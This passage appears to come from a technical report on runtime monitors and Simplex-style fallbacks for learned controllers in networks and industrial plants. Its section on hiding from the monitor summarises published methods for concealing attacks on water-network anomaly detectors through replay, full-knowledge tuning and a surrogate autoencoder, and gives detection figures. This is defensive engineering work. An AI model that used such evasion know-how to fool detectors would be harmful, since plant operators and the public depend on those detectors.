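A proof about Aurora applies only while Aurora's measurements stay within the stated range, but Aurora keeps setting the sending rate when they leave it. A runtime monitor runs beside a deployed model and flags inputs or outputs that should not be trusted, so that an operator or a simpler controller can take over.

### Three types of monitor

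Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, classify monitors by the problem they look for.

- A domain monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, the conditions under which its designers mean it to work. For example, an operator might allow Aurora only on links with a latency of 50 to 500 milliseconds, the range it was trained on. The monitor has to measure the latency separately, because Aurora doesn't receive the latency itself.
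- A distribution monitor (the usual term is out-of-distribution detection) checks whether an input resembles the training data. When the standby pump in the water plant starts, the plant is still inside its domain, but the week of training data contains nothing similar.
- A scope monitor looks for signs that this particular model is making an error, either in its output or in the activity of its hidden layers. For the jamming detector, it could flag any output that rates "interference" and "no interference" as almost equally likely.

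A model can work well on unusual inputs. Aurora performed well at a bandwidth far above its training maximum, so a monitor that flagged every unfamiliar bandwidth would have interrupted it unnecessarily. Models can also make errors on familiar inputs. A malicious flow can have exactly the same features as harmless flows in the training data, in which case no distribution monitor can flag it. A scope monitor may also miss it if the model assigns a high probability to the wrong label.

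### How the scores work

Rule-based input checks catch impossible values, but most distribution and scope monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold.

Reconstruction error is the score that Kitsune uses. If an autoencoder receives n values xᵢ and outputs the values x̂ᵢ, the error is

ε = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector for water networks that sets its threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on its training data. At one record per second, about 430 normal records a day would exceed that threshold, so the detector averages the error over a window, such as one minute, before comparing it with the threshold.

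Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the average of the training data, taking into account how the features vary together:

M² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the training data and Σ is its covariance matrix. For two features u and v, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation ρ, this becomes

M² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²)

Let u be a pump's speed and v the flow through it, with a correlation of 0.9.

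| Reading | u | v | M² | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump fast, flow high | 2 | 2 | 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Pump slightly fast, flow slightly low | 1 | −1 | 3.8 / 0.19 = 20 | 4.5 |

Each value in the second reading is closer to average, but the combination is much more unusual. If normal readings follow a Gaussian distribution, about 12 percent have a distance at least as large as the first reading's, but only about one in 22,000 has a distance as large as the second's. Developers can also compute the distance from a model's hidden-layer activity instead of its inputs. Dario and colleagues would call that check a scope monitor, because an odd value could come from the input or the model.

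The energy score uses the scores zᵢ that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities:

E = −T × ln Σ exp(zᵢ/T)

With T = 1, scores of 4 and 0 have an energy of −4.02, while scores of 14 and 10 give the same probabilities but an energy of −14.02. Energy therefore reflects the overall size of the scores, which is lost in the probabilities. Unfamiliar inputs often produce low scores for every class, which raises the energy, so the monitor flags inputs with high energy.

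Conformal p-values turn any of these scores into a controlled false-alarm rate. The developers set aside n normal inputs that the model didn't train on and compute their scores. For a new input with score s,

p = (1 + number of those n scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 normal inputs score at least as high as a new input, the new input's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A monitor that flags every input with a p-value at or below 0.01 will flag at most 1 percent of normal inputs on average. With n normal inputs to compare against, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 normal inputs.

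A classifier can also compute a p-value for each class and output every label whose p-value is above a set limit. If no label qualifies, it abstains. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (2019) applies such a method to the 1999 competition data that NSL-KDD is based on. With the limit at 0.05 percent, the method had an estimated 95 percent chance of abstaining on a type of connection missing from its training data.

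The conformal guarantee holds only while normal inputs come from the same distribution as the n inputs set aside. The National Academies list the lack of a general method for calibrating complex uncertainty estimates as a research gap. Simple estimates are easier to calibrate because developers can keep adjusting them during operation if the correct answers arrive soon after the predictions. A sender running Aurora can soon measure whether its rate caused delays, but the operators of a NIDS may never learn which flows were malicious.

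### One strange input or a slow drift

A monitor that judges one input at a time is bad at detecting small, lasting changes. Suppose a monitor's score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in normal operation, and sensor wear raises the mean to 0.2. If the threshold is 3.94, the monitor raises a false alarm about once every 25,000 inputs in normal operation. After the change, it takes about 11,000 inputs on average to raise an alarm.

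A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up small deviations instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 0.1)

Here sₜ is the newest score. Subtracting 0.1 pulls the sum back towards zero in normal operation, but after the change the sum grows by an average of 0.1 per input. With an alarm limit of 30, the false-alarm rate is again about one in 25,000 inputs, but the monitor now detects the change after about 260 inputs.

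These figures assume that successive scores are independent, which isn't true of second-by-second readings from a water tank. Correlated errors add up and cause more false alarms, so developers should set the limit using long recordings of normal operation. A cumulative sum may also react too slowly to a sudden fault, which is a reason to run both kinds of monitor.

A drift alarm doesn't identify the cause, which could be a worn sensor, new equipment or an attacker forging readings. Letting the monitor adapt to the new readings automatically would be risky, because an attacker could then shift its baseline a little at a time.

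### Monitoring a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested all three types of monitor on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or marked one where there was none.

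The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits for a normal approach. The distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content, and flagged extreme values. The scope monitor recorded the network's internal activity during correct detections, drew boxes around those values, and flagged activity outside them.

The researchers measured safety gain (errors caught), residual hazard (errors missed) and availability cost (correct outputs rejected), each as a percentage of all images. The last column can be calculated from the others.

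| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

(The network's reported recall of 78.1 percent would imply errors on at least 21.9 percent of images, so the figures are slightly inconsistent.)

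Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors. Their combined gain was almost the sum of their individual gains, so they mostly caught different errors. But they also rejected 41 percent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught the same share of errors. The domain and distribution monitors were barely better than chance at picking out errors, because the network handled most unusual images correctly. This measure undervalues a domain monitor, which is meant to enforce the agreed conditions even when the model is right.

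In a second test, the researchers corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and other effects. With the mildest noise, the network made errors on 31.9 percent of images. The distribution monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting 99.8 percent of the images. The scope monitor caught about an eighth of the errors. Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for rare corruptions, but they conclude that availability with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical systems.

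The experiment concerns images, so its percentages say nothing about the rates to expect on network traffic. The monitors were also deliberately simple.

### Detectors on a real plant

The closest industrial experiment is in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), which compares eleven anomaly detectors on a simulated chemical process with 53 data channels and on a real sodium-cooled test loop with 143. These detectors are meant to find attacks on the plant rather than errors by another model, but they use the same kinds of score as a distribution monitor.

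Blakely altered recorded data to imitate attacks and set each detector's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, raises about three false alarms a day. The table shows the percentage of altered readings flagged by the best detector of each kind, classical and neural. The classical detectors include one based on Mahalanobis distance and one that uses a linear form of reconstruction error. The neural detectors are an autoencoder and a network that forecasts the next readings.

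| Disturbance | Plant, classical | Plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Related readings moved together | 100 | 2 | 100 | 41 |
| Sensors becoming noisier | 100 | 0 | 100 | 79 |
| Oscillating flow | 6 | 1 | 100 | 34 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these disturbances stayed within each channel's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would have missed them. The neural detectors never flagged more than 12 percent of the altered readings in any disturbance on the real plant, although one caught all of the drift on the simulator. The comparison somewhat favors the classical detectors because it included four of them and only two neural ones. Replay probably succeeded because both processes were running steadily, so earlier recordings looked much like current readings.

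One classical detector measured only how fast readings changed. It did no better than chance when a disturbance shifted a reading by a constant amount, because the differences between successive readings stayed the same. It rated frozen sensors as less suspicious than normal ones, since a frozen reading has no noise. Detectors that compared the levels of readings caught the frozen sensors easily. An operator who runs several monitors should therefore choose ones that measure different things.

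The tests can't show how well the detectors work after months of drift, because the training data included the test period. The plant's record also contains no startups or shutdowns, the conditions in which Blakely expects neural detectors to do better.

### Classifiers that abstain

A monitor can reject a classifier's output when it seems unreliable. In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) argue that the surrounding system can handle a missing output more easily than a wrong one. Their monitor, SPROUT, accepts or rejects each output based on several measures of uncertainty, without access to the classifier's internals. Across 35 datasets, they report that it rejected a significant portion of the errors, and in some cases all of them.

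In related experiments, the group used a simpler design that rejected an output if a second model flagged the input or the classifier's probability was below 80 percent. To simulate unfamiliar conditions, the researchers left some kinds of attack or fault out of the training data. The table gives the results for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

| Data | Errors without monitor | Errors with monitor | Outputs rejected | Rejected outputs that were wrong |
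|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions (successor to CICIDS2017) | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 44% |
| Faults in a control system | 12.6% | under 0.1% | 12.6% | 99% |
| Software errors | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 52% |

The monitor was nearly perfect on the control-system data. On the intrusion data, it removed four-fifths of the errors but also rejected 12.5 percent of all records unnecessarily. At that rate, a network with a million flows a day would have 125,000 needless rejections.

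On the intrusion data, the 80 percent rule used alone with the random forest rejected only about 0.1 percent of outputs and left the error rate at 12.3 percent, because the forest assigned high confidence even to wrong outputs. With logistic regression, a simpler model, the same rule cut errors from 24.5 to 1.7 percent but rejected 62 percent of outputs. Developers therefore can't copy a confidence threshold from one model to another. Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues report in *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* that combining several rejection strategies gave a favorable balance of accuracy, rejections and cost.

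### Hiding from the monitor

A monitor is another model or threshold, so an attacker can include it in the calculation. If s is the monitor's score and θ its threshold, the evasion problem gains one condition:

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e and s(x + d) ≤ θ

This makes the attack harder, but often still possible. Erba and colleagues studied attackers who disturb a water network and alter the sensor readings to hide it. Their target was the autoencoder detector with the 99.5th-percentile threshold, and they tested three methods:

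- Replay sends readings recorded during normal operation.
- An attacker with full knowledge finds the reading with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from its normal range, and repeats until the total error falls below the threshold.
- An attacker who knows only the general type of detector trains an autoencoder on intercepted normal readings. It turns abnormal readings into normal-looking ones without querying the detector.

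The table gives the percentage of attack records that the detector caught when the attacker could change every reading. BATADAL is a simulated network with 43 variables. WADI is a real test plant, and the study used 82 of its sensors.

| Dataset | No concealment | Replay | Full knowledge | Own autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | 60 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| WADI | 68 | 7 | 7 | 31 |

Replay works so well because the readings really are normal. It is much less effective if the attacker controls only some of the sensors, because the replayed readings no longer fit the live ones. On BATADAL, replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 variables made the detector catch more of the attack than with no concealment. On WADI, however, replaying as few as three readings helped the attacker.

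The other methods work better with partial control. The attacker with full knowledge cut detection on WADI from 68 to 12 percent by changing 4 of the 82 readings. An attacker who did not know the detector's internals, and could read and change only the sensors on one industrial controller, still cut it to 45 percent. The same restricted attacker cut detection on BATADAL from 60 to 39 percent.

The attacker's autoencoder needed about 5 milliseconds per record on WADI, which produces one record a second, so speed was not much of an obstacle. In a live test on the plant, Erba and colleagues manipulated pumps and valves in five ways. The detector caught four of the five manipulations, but none when the readings were changed to hide them. The researchers simulated those changes and assumed the attacker could control every reading.

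Authenticating every sensor's signal would prevent these changes in transit, but Erba and colleagues point out that an attacker could also make them on the computer that runs the detector.

### Setting the threshold

A controller that makes one decision every 100 milliseconds makes 864,000 a day. If its monitor rejects 2 percent of them, it rejects 17,280 a day, or one every five seconds on average.

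How long the system runs without its model depends on how the rejections are spread over time. If they come in one block, the system spends 29 minutes of the day without its model. If they are scattered at random and each one hands control to a fallback for a second, the fallback runs about 18 percent of the time, or more than four hours a day. Reporting only "98 percent availability" would hide this difference.

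Designers can derive the threshold from two limits, the number of missed hazards they can tolerate per day (H) and the number of needless interruptions (I). Let N be the number of decisions per day and q the share of them in which the model makes a hazardous error. For a threshold θ, let m(θ) be the share of those errors that the monitor misses and r(θ) the share of acceptable outputs that it rejects. Then

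N × q × m(θ) ≤ H, so m(θ) ≤ H / (Nq)

N × (1 − q) × r(θ) ≤ I, so r(θ) ≤ I / (N(1 − q))

Suppose the controller makes a hazardous error once in 100,000 decisions, or 8.64 times a day. The designers can tolerate one missed hazard a week and ten needless interruptions a day.

- The monitor may miss at most (1/7) / 8.64, or 1.7 percent, of the hazardous errors.
- It may reject at most 10 / 864,000 of the acceptable outputs, or about one in 86,400.

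If a monitor rejects outputs that score above a threshold θ, raising θ leads to fewer interruptions but more missed hazards. Designers can first find the lowest θ that meets the interruption limit on recordings of normal operation, then check whether it also meets the hazard limit. If it doesn't, no threshold will meet both limits, and they need a better monitor, a better model or a fallback that makes interruptions less disruptive.

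Requiring three flags in a row can also reduce interruptions. If a monitor wrongly flags 2 percent of outputs independently, about 0.0008 percent of decisions, or seven a day, will complete a run of three. But false flags tend to come in clusters, so the real number will be higher. The rule also delays the response by 200 milliseconds and misses any hazard that ends sooner.

The hazard limit is harder to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor misses no more than 1.7 percent of hazardous errors, the testers would need about 180 such errors, and the monitor would have to catch them all. They can create some through simulation or staged faults, but the result then applies only to errors of those kinds. If the threat model includes an attacker, the testers should measure m(θ) with attacks designed to keep the score below θ, because an attacker looks for the errors that the monitor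 misses.

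## How should a learned controller be stress-tested and backed up?

A congestion controller's low performance reveals a mistake only if another controller could have done better under the same network conditions. A tester who searched only for the conditions in which the controller performs worst would soon arrive at a link that carries almost no data, where every controller does badly and there is nothing to fix.

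Suppose a controller's score runs from 0 to 1, and a tester tries two scenarios.

| Scenario | Learned controller | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link that carries almost nothing | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Fast link that sometimes drops packets | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

A search for low scores would return the nearly dead link, although the lossy link is the one where developers could improve the controller.

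### Searching for regret

The difference in the last column is the controller's regret, the gap between what it achieved and the best achievable under the same conditions. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, built a testing tool called REGUARD that searches for it:

R(e) = J(best reference; e) − J(controller; e)

Here e is a scenario, a sequence of network conditions such as a link's bandwidth, loss and delay in each interval. J is the controller's expected total reward in that scenario. For congestion control, the reward weights delivery rate by 0.60 and low delay by 0.25, and subtracts loss weighted by 0.15.

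Nobody can compute the best possible controller for every scenario, so REGUARD mostly uses the best of several existing controllers as its reference. For Sage, a congestion controller that learned from recordings of hand-written controllers, the references are CUBIC, NewReno and BBR. BBR sets its sending rate based on estimates of the link's bandwidth and minimum latency.

The search has two levels. At the outer level, a separate learned program chooses the link conditions for each interval, within limits the operator sets. At the inner level, REGUARD runs Sage and the three references under those conditions and picks the reference with the highest reward. The outer program's reward is the resulting regret, so it learns to build scenarios in which Sage does badly and at least one reference does well. Each controller has its own emulated network because its packets affect the queue it meets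 later, but the link conditions change at the same moment in every network.

The regret in any scenario that REGUARD finds is a lower bound on the worst-case regret. Hè and colleagues also prove that it is within ε + δ of the true worst case, where ε is how far the outer search fell short of the best scenario it could have found and δ is the error from using an imperfect reference. But the theorem assumes a value for ε, which testers usually cannot measure. A small regret may therefore mean only that the search was poor, though a large one still demonstrates a weakness.

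### What the search found

Hè and colleagues tested three controllers: Sage, Pensieve (which controls video), and Park (which assigns incoming jobs to ten servers). They report a performance loss of 43 to 64 percent for all three in their abstract, but give percentages only for Sage and Park in their results.

In REGUARD's scenarios, Sage performed on average 63.8 percent below the best reference, compared with 1.7 percent on ordinary network recordings and 40.7 percent in random scenarios. Park's gap in completion time was 43.5 percent in REGUARD's scenarios, compared with 0.3 percent on ordinary workloads. An older method that searches for low performance instead of regret found a gap of 7 percent for Park.

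On a fast link with intermittent packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94 percent lower than BBR's. In another scenario, when the bandwidth dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11 and took more than nine seconds to regain half its original size, while BBR took 50 milliseconds. But BBR's quick recovery has a risk, because its window averaged about 1,100 packets in the second after the drop, which is more than two seconds of data at 5 megabits per second. An operator who cares mainly about delay might want a different reward.

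Park made the simpler mistake of sending 76.3 percent of jobs to one slow server, up from 5.6 percent on ordinary workloads. Yet at least one fast server was idle for 98 percent of Park's decisions.

Searching for high regret can still turn up scenarios in which no choice would work well. In the most extreme case found for Pensieve, the link carried 1 kilobit per second. Pensieve chose a video rate of 4,300 kilobits per second, while the reference chose 300. Each four-second piece of video would take nearly five hours to download with Pensieve's choice and 20 minutes with the reference's, too long for any viewer. Regret measures only the difference between the two choices, so it can be huge even when the better one is useless. Operators can avoid such cases by setting a realistic minimum bandwidth before the search.

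### Rules instead of retraining

Training a controller on the scenarios where it fails can make it worse elsewhere. When Hè and colleagues fine-tuned Sage on difficult scenarios, it recovered only part of the lost throughput on the lossy link, and it performed worse on ordinary recordings. In the worst case, its gap on those recordings became about 15 times as large. The same weights produce all of Sage's decisions, so an update that makes it send faster after a loss also changes what it does on links where it was already performing well.

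REGUARD leaves the weights alone and corrects some of the outputs. It compares the controller's decisions with those of the best reference in the high-regret scenarios, and labels each situation "back off", "push harder" or "abstain". A rule-learning program then finds simple conditions that predict the labels. One rule for Sage, for example, increases its output by a fixed step under these conditions:

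- Packet loss is in the top 5 percent of its ordinary range.
- Latency is in the lowest quarter.
- The recent delivery rate is in the lowest tenth.

For Pensieve and Park, the rules limit which video rates or servers the controller may choose. If no rule applies, its decision stands.

On scenarios held back from rule learning, the first set of rules removed 85 percent of Pensieve's gap, 80 percent of Sage's and 79 percent of Park's. Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controllers and learned new rules from what they found. After three rounds, the gap that the search could find for Sage had fallen from 63.8 to 3.8 percent. This is stronger evidence than a test on the original scenarios, because each search adapted to the rules already in place. The rules also improved performance slightly on ordinary recordings. They took little time to run, raising the share of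 Sage's 10-millisecond interval spent on decisions from 41 to about 50 percent.

The rules worked less well on some scenarios from other search tools. On those from Indago, they removed only 22 percent of Pensieve's gap and 36 percent of Park's.

Some rules could also do harm outside the test conditions. High loss with low latency can mean that a link is dropping packets at random, but it can also mean congestion on a link with small buffers. If the cause is congestion, a controller should slow down, as whiRL's proof about Aurora required, but the rule quoted above could make Sage speed up. Hè and colleagues left fairness between several flows to future work, so their results don't show what happens when many Sage senders speed up at the same time.

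### A test that learned controllers won

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, found learned controllers more robust than hand-written ones. They trained an adversary, a program that varies a link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second to make a particular controller use as little of it as possible. They limited the average change to 48 megabits per second per step because no controller could cope with a link that jumps constantly between the extremes.

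They also penalized the adversary whenever queuing delay fell below its usual level. A controller can reduce delay by sending less, so without this penalty, lower utilization (the share of available bandwidth in use) might reflect a different tradeoff between delay and utilization rather than a failure.

Chen and colleagues trained one adversary against each of six controllers, saved the most damaging bandwidth trace from each, and ran every controller on all six traces. The table gives utilization in percent. The last column shows the drop, in percentage points, from random bandwidth to the worst trace.

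| Controller | Random bandwidth | Trace built against it | Worst of the six traces | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 7 |
| Orca (learned) | 95.6 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 12 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 17 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 18 |
| CUBIC | 94.5 | 86.8 | 75.7 | 19 |
| LP | 85.6 | 75.4 | 56.0 | 30 |

The learned controllers lost 7 and 12 points, while the hand-written ones lost 17 to 30. LP's designers meant it to give way to other traffic, which partly explains its result.

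The advantage is less clear if each controller faces only its own adversary. Orca then loses 10 points, about the same as LP and more than CUBIC, which loses 8. The traces built against other controllers are still fair tests, since a real network can produce any of them. LP lost 10 points to the adversary trained against it but 30 on a trace built against Canopy. The adversaries therefore fell well short of the worst case, and a better search could change the ranking.

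In a separate test, Chen and colleagues distorted each controller's measurement of minimum latency by up to 50 percent. Utilization fell by about 3 points for Canopy, 8 for Orca, 11 for Vegas and 15 for BBR.

Chen and colleagues also continued Orca's training with adversarial bandwidth traces mixed in. When each training trace had a one-in-five chance of being adversarial, Orca's utilization on the trace built against it rose from 85.49 to 91.66 percent. The effect on ordinary performance is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for the retrained version on random bandwidth, 94.65 and 90.82 percent, compared with 95.58 percent for the original. When four in five training traces were adversarial, utilization on random bandwidth fell to 33.72 percent. At one in ten, the retrained Orca did worse than the original on both kinds of trace. Chen and colleagues do not report training a new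 adversary against the retrained controller, so the gain may apply mainly to the kind of trace used in training.

### Reconciling the two results

The studies tested different learned controllers under different conditions. In Orca and Canopy, CUBIC keeps running between the learned decisions, whereas Sage has no hand-written controller underneath. The adversaries in CCLab changed only bandwidth, but REGUARD could also change loss and delay. Sage's 94 percent shortfall occurred on a lossy link.

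They also measured different things. CCLab compares a controller with its own performance on random bandwidth, while REGUARD compares it with other controllers under the same conditions. CCLab's figures allow a rough calculation of regret, ignoring delay:

- On the trace built against Canopy, Canopy reached 82.7 percent and the best hand-written controller 83.3 percent, so its regret was less than one point.
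- On the trace built against Orca, Orca reached 85.5 percent and the best hand-written controller 95.8 percent, so its regret was about 10 points.

Orca's failure is the better one for developers to target, but regret depends on which references are used. Orca reached 90.1 percent on Canopy's trace, so adding Orca to the references would raise Canopy's regret to about 7 points.

REGUARD also searches only for cases where a learned controller does worse than a hand-written one, so it can't show which kind is more robust overall. Both results can be true if learned controllers handle most of the difficult conditions better but fail badly in a few. An operator who accepts that tradeoff needs a backup to take over when the learned controller fails.

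### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have used such a backup, the Simplex architecture, since the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that engineers don't fully trust, a simple, trusted controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

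The trusted controller doesn't have to do everything the learned one does, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. In a water plant, it might only close the inlet valve, which eventually interrupts the supply but prevents an overflow.

The monitor has to switch while the trusted controller can still prevent the accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the trusted controller, starting from there, can keep the system within its limits from then on. Take the example tank again, with its floor area of 1.5 square metres, and suppose that the water must stay below 1.0 metre. At most 2.0 cubic metres an hour flow in, and a takeover needs three minutes. In the worst case, the inlet stays fully open during the takeover and nothing flows out:

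- The level rises by 2.0 / 1.5 = 1.33 metres an hour, or 2.2 centimetres a minute.
- In three minutes it rises by 6.7 centimetres.
- The switch must therefore occur by 1.0 − 0.067 = 0.933 metres, or about 0.93 metres.

If the monitor reads the level once a minute, the water can rise another 2.2 centimetres before the next reading, so the threshold has to be 0.91 metres. Allowing for a sensor error of 1 centimetre lowers the threshold to 0.90 metres.

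A less cautious monitor could use the current flows to decide when to switch. With 1.4 cubic metres an hour flowing out, the water rises by only 2 centimetres in the three minutes a takeover needs, so the monitor would switch at 0.98 metres. If the outlet then becomes blocked, the level reaches almost 1.05 metres before the takeover is complete.

Few systems are as simple as a tank. Nesti and colleagues tested the architecture on an inverted pendulum, which a motor has to keep upright. They approximated its recoverable states with an ellipsoid, knowing that it excluded some of them, and the monitor switched controllers when the pendulum left this region. Strictly, the monitor should predict the next state, because one bad command could push the pendulum from inside the region to an unrecoverable state. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time, and say that the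 problem never occurred in their experiments. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching conditions computed in advance are quick to check but can be overly cautious.

In the usual Simplex approach, engineers verify the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic instead of the neural network, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the proof about the backup controller, which is useful when the backup is also too complex to verify. In the tank, for example, the system could accept a new command only after confirming that a complete shutdown plan would still work afterwards. Otherwise, it would follow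 the last plan that passed.

### Switching back

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional design in which the backup controller stays in control permanently once it takes over. This is safe but gives up the learned controller's advantages after a single alarm. But if the system switches back at the same threshold that triggered the takeover, the two controllers may keep replacing each other.

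Suppose the learned controller keeps the inlet fully open, water flows out at 1.4 cubic metres an hour, and the only threshold is 0.93 metres. The water rises by 2 centimetres during the three-minute takeover. Once the inlet is closed, the level falls back to 0.93 metres in just over a minute, and the learned controller opens the inlet again. The valve would repeat this cycle about every four minutes.

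A lower threshold for switching back avoids this. If the learned controller regains control only at 0.80 metres, a full cycle takes about half an hour, which gives operators time to notice the problem. Nesti and colleagues also used a lower threshold with the pendulum. Their learned controller regained control only below 0.1, on a scale from 0 (perfectly balanced) to 1 (the edge of the region).

### Fallbacks for video streaming

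A network monitor often has no physical limit like the tank's to check, so it has to assess whether the learned controller is still reliable. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) tested this with Pensieve. The fallback was a simple rule that picks the video quality based on how much video is already in the viewer's buffer.

One study tested Pensieve, a learned controller that chooses video quality, on six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks and four synthetic. Pensieve beat a simple rule for choosing quality in all six cases where it was trained and tested on the same kind of network. In the 30 combinations where training and test conditions differed, it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

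Rotman and colleagues compared three signals for switching to the simple rule:

- Recent download speeds look unlike those in the training data.
- Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different starting weights, disagree about what to do.
- Five networks that predict Pensieve's future reward disagree with one another.

The monitors required repeated warnings before switching, such as three in a row for the download-speed signal.

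Rotman and colleagues tuned the three monitors so that each lowered Pensieve's performance by the same amount in familiar conditions, where Pensieve with a monitor still beat the simple rule. In unfamiliar conditions, all three improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results. The download-speed signal gave the best average and worst-case results, and its monitor took less than eight seconds to train. Disagreement between copies of Pensieve was the least useful signal, and its average result was still worse than random choice. The researchers suspect that the copies had learned different but equally good strategies, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions.

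The researchers call these results preliminary, and they cover only one learned controller and one video. But they suggest that a simple check on the inputs can be a better trigger for the fallback than an elaborate measure of the model's confidence. *Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar fallback for live calls, switching to hand-written methods when uncertainty is high.

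A fallback can also leave gaps in a controller's training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) describes a learned video controller that ran only while the buffer was fairly full. Below a threshold, a simple rule took over. This protected viewers during training, but the controller never learned what to do when the buffer was low. To address this, the researchers gave the controller buffer readings that were lower than the true level, so it could practise without interrupting the video.

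### Attackers who force the fallback

An attacker who can trigger the monitor can decide which controller runs. For example, forcing Aurora to hand over to CUBIC could waste a lot of capacity on a variable link. The attacker can also choose conditions in which the fallback performs poorly. On the trace that Chen and colleagues built against Vegas, Orca used 90.9 percent of the bandwidth and CUBIC used 75.7 percent.

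Designers should therefore stress-test the fallback as thoroughly as the learned controller, assuming it might run for days. REGUARD's method would work for this too, with the fallback as the target and other controllers as the references.

How the system switches back to the learned controller also affects what an attacker can do. If it waits for an operator's approval, one false alarm can disable the learned controller until somebody responds. If it switches back automatically, the attacker can cause repeated switching. A reasonable compromise is to allow a few automatic returns a day and then require approval. Authenticating the monitor's inputs makes both attacks harder.

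### Faults that both controllers share

A backup doesn't help if the same fault disables both controllers. If an attacker lowered the reported level in the example tank by 210 millimetres, as in the SWaT overflow attack, the monitor would read 0.93 metres when the real level was 1.14, and the tank would already have overflowed. A mechanical float switch would still work because it doesn't depend on the reported level.

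The learned controller and its backup can also share software and hardware. Nesti and colleagues run the learned controller in one virtual machine and the monitor, the trusted controller and the motor controls in another. If the learned controller crashes or an intruder takes over its operating system, the trusted controller can continue. In their pendulum test system, the monitor also switches to the trusted controller when the learned controller's outputs stop arriving on time. But both virtual machines run on the same chip. In a second test system, a small rover, both controllers and the monitor also depend on the same laser distance sensor.

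Orca already contains CUBIC, so using CUBIC as its fallback has a similar weakness. The fallback would protect against a bad decision by the neural network, but not against a fault in CUBIC or in the operating system's networking code.

Designers can look for shared faults by listing everything each controller needs, including sensors, power, clocks and network connections, and disabling each item in turn during a test.

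### When a person takes over

In some plants, the fallback is an operator, so the three minutes in the tank calculation have to cover noticing the alarm, understanding it, deciding what to do and reaching the valve. An average time is too short, because many takeovers will be slower. If the slowest operator in unannounced drills needs six minutes, the switch has to happen by 0.87 metres instead of 0.93.

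Operators also lose practice when the learned controller does the routine work. If a plant needs one manual takeover a year and has five shift teams, each team will face one about every five years. By then, some of its members may never have run the process by hand. Like the video controller that never encountered a low buffer, operators need exposure to rare conditions. They can get it by running the plant manually at scheduled times and rehearsing rare faults on a simulator, including faults in which a sensor gives false readings.

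When the alarm sounds, operators need to see why the monitor rejected the learned controller, what the controller last did, and which readings are in doubt.

An automatic fallback that closes the inlet as soon as the monitor raises the alarm is safer than relying on operators to act within minutes. With 1.4 cubic metres an hour flowing out, a tank filled to 0.90 metres takes nearly an hour to empty, so the operators have most of that hour to find the fault before the supply stops.

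## What must a secure pipeline do at each stage?

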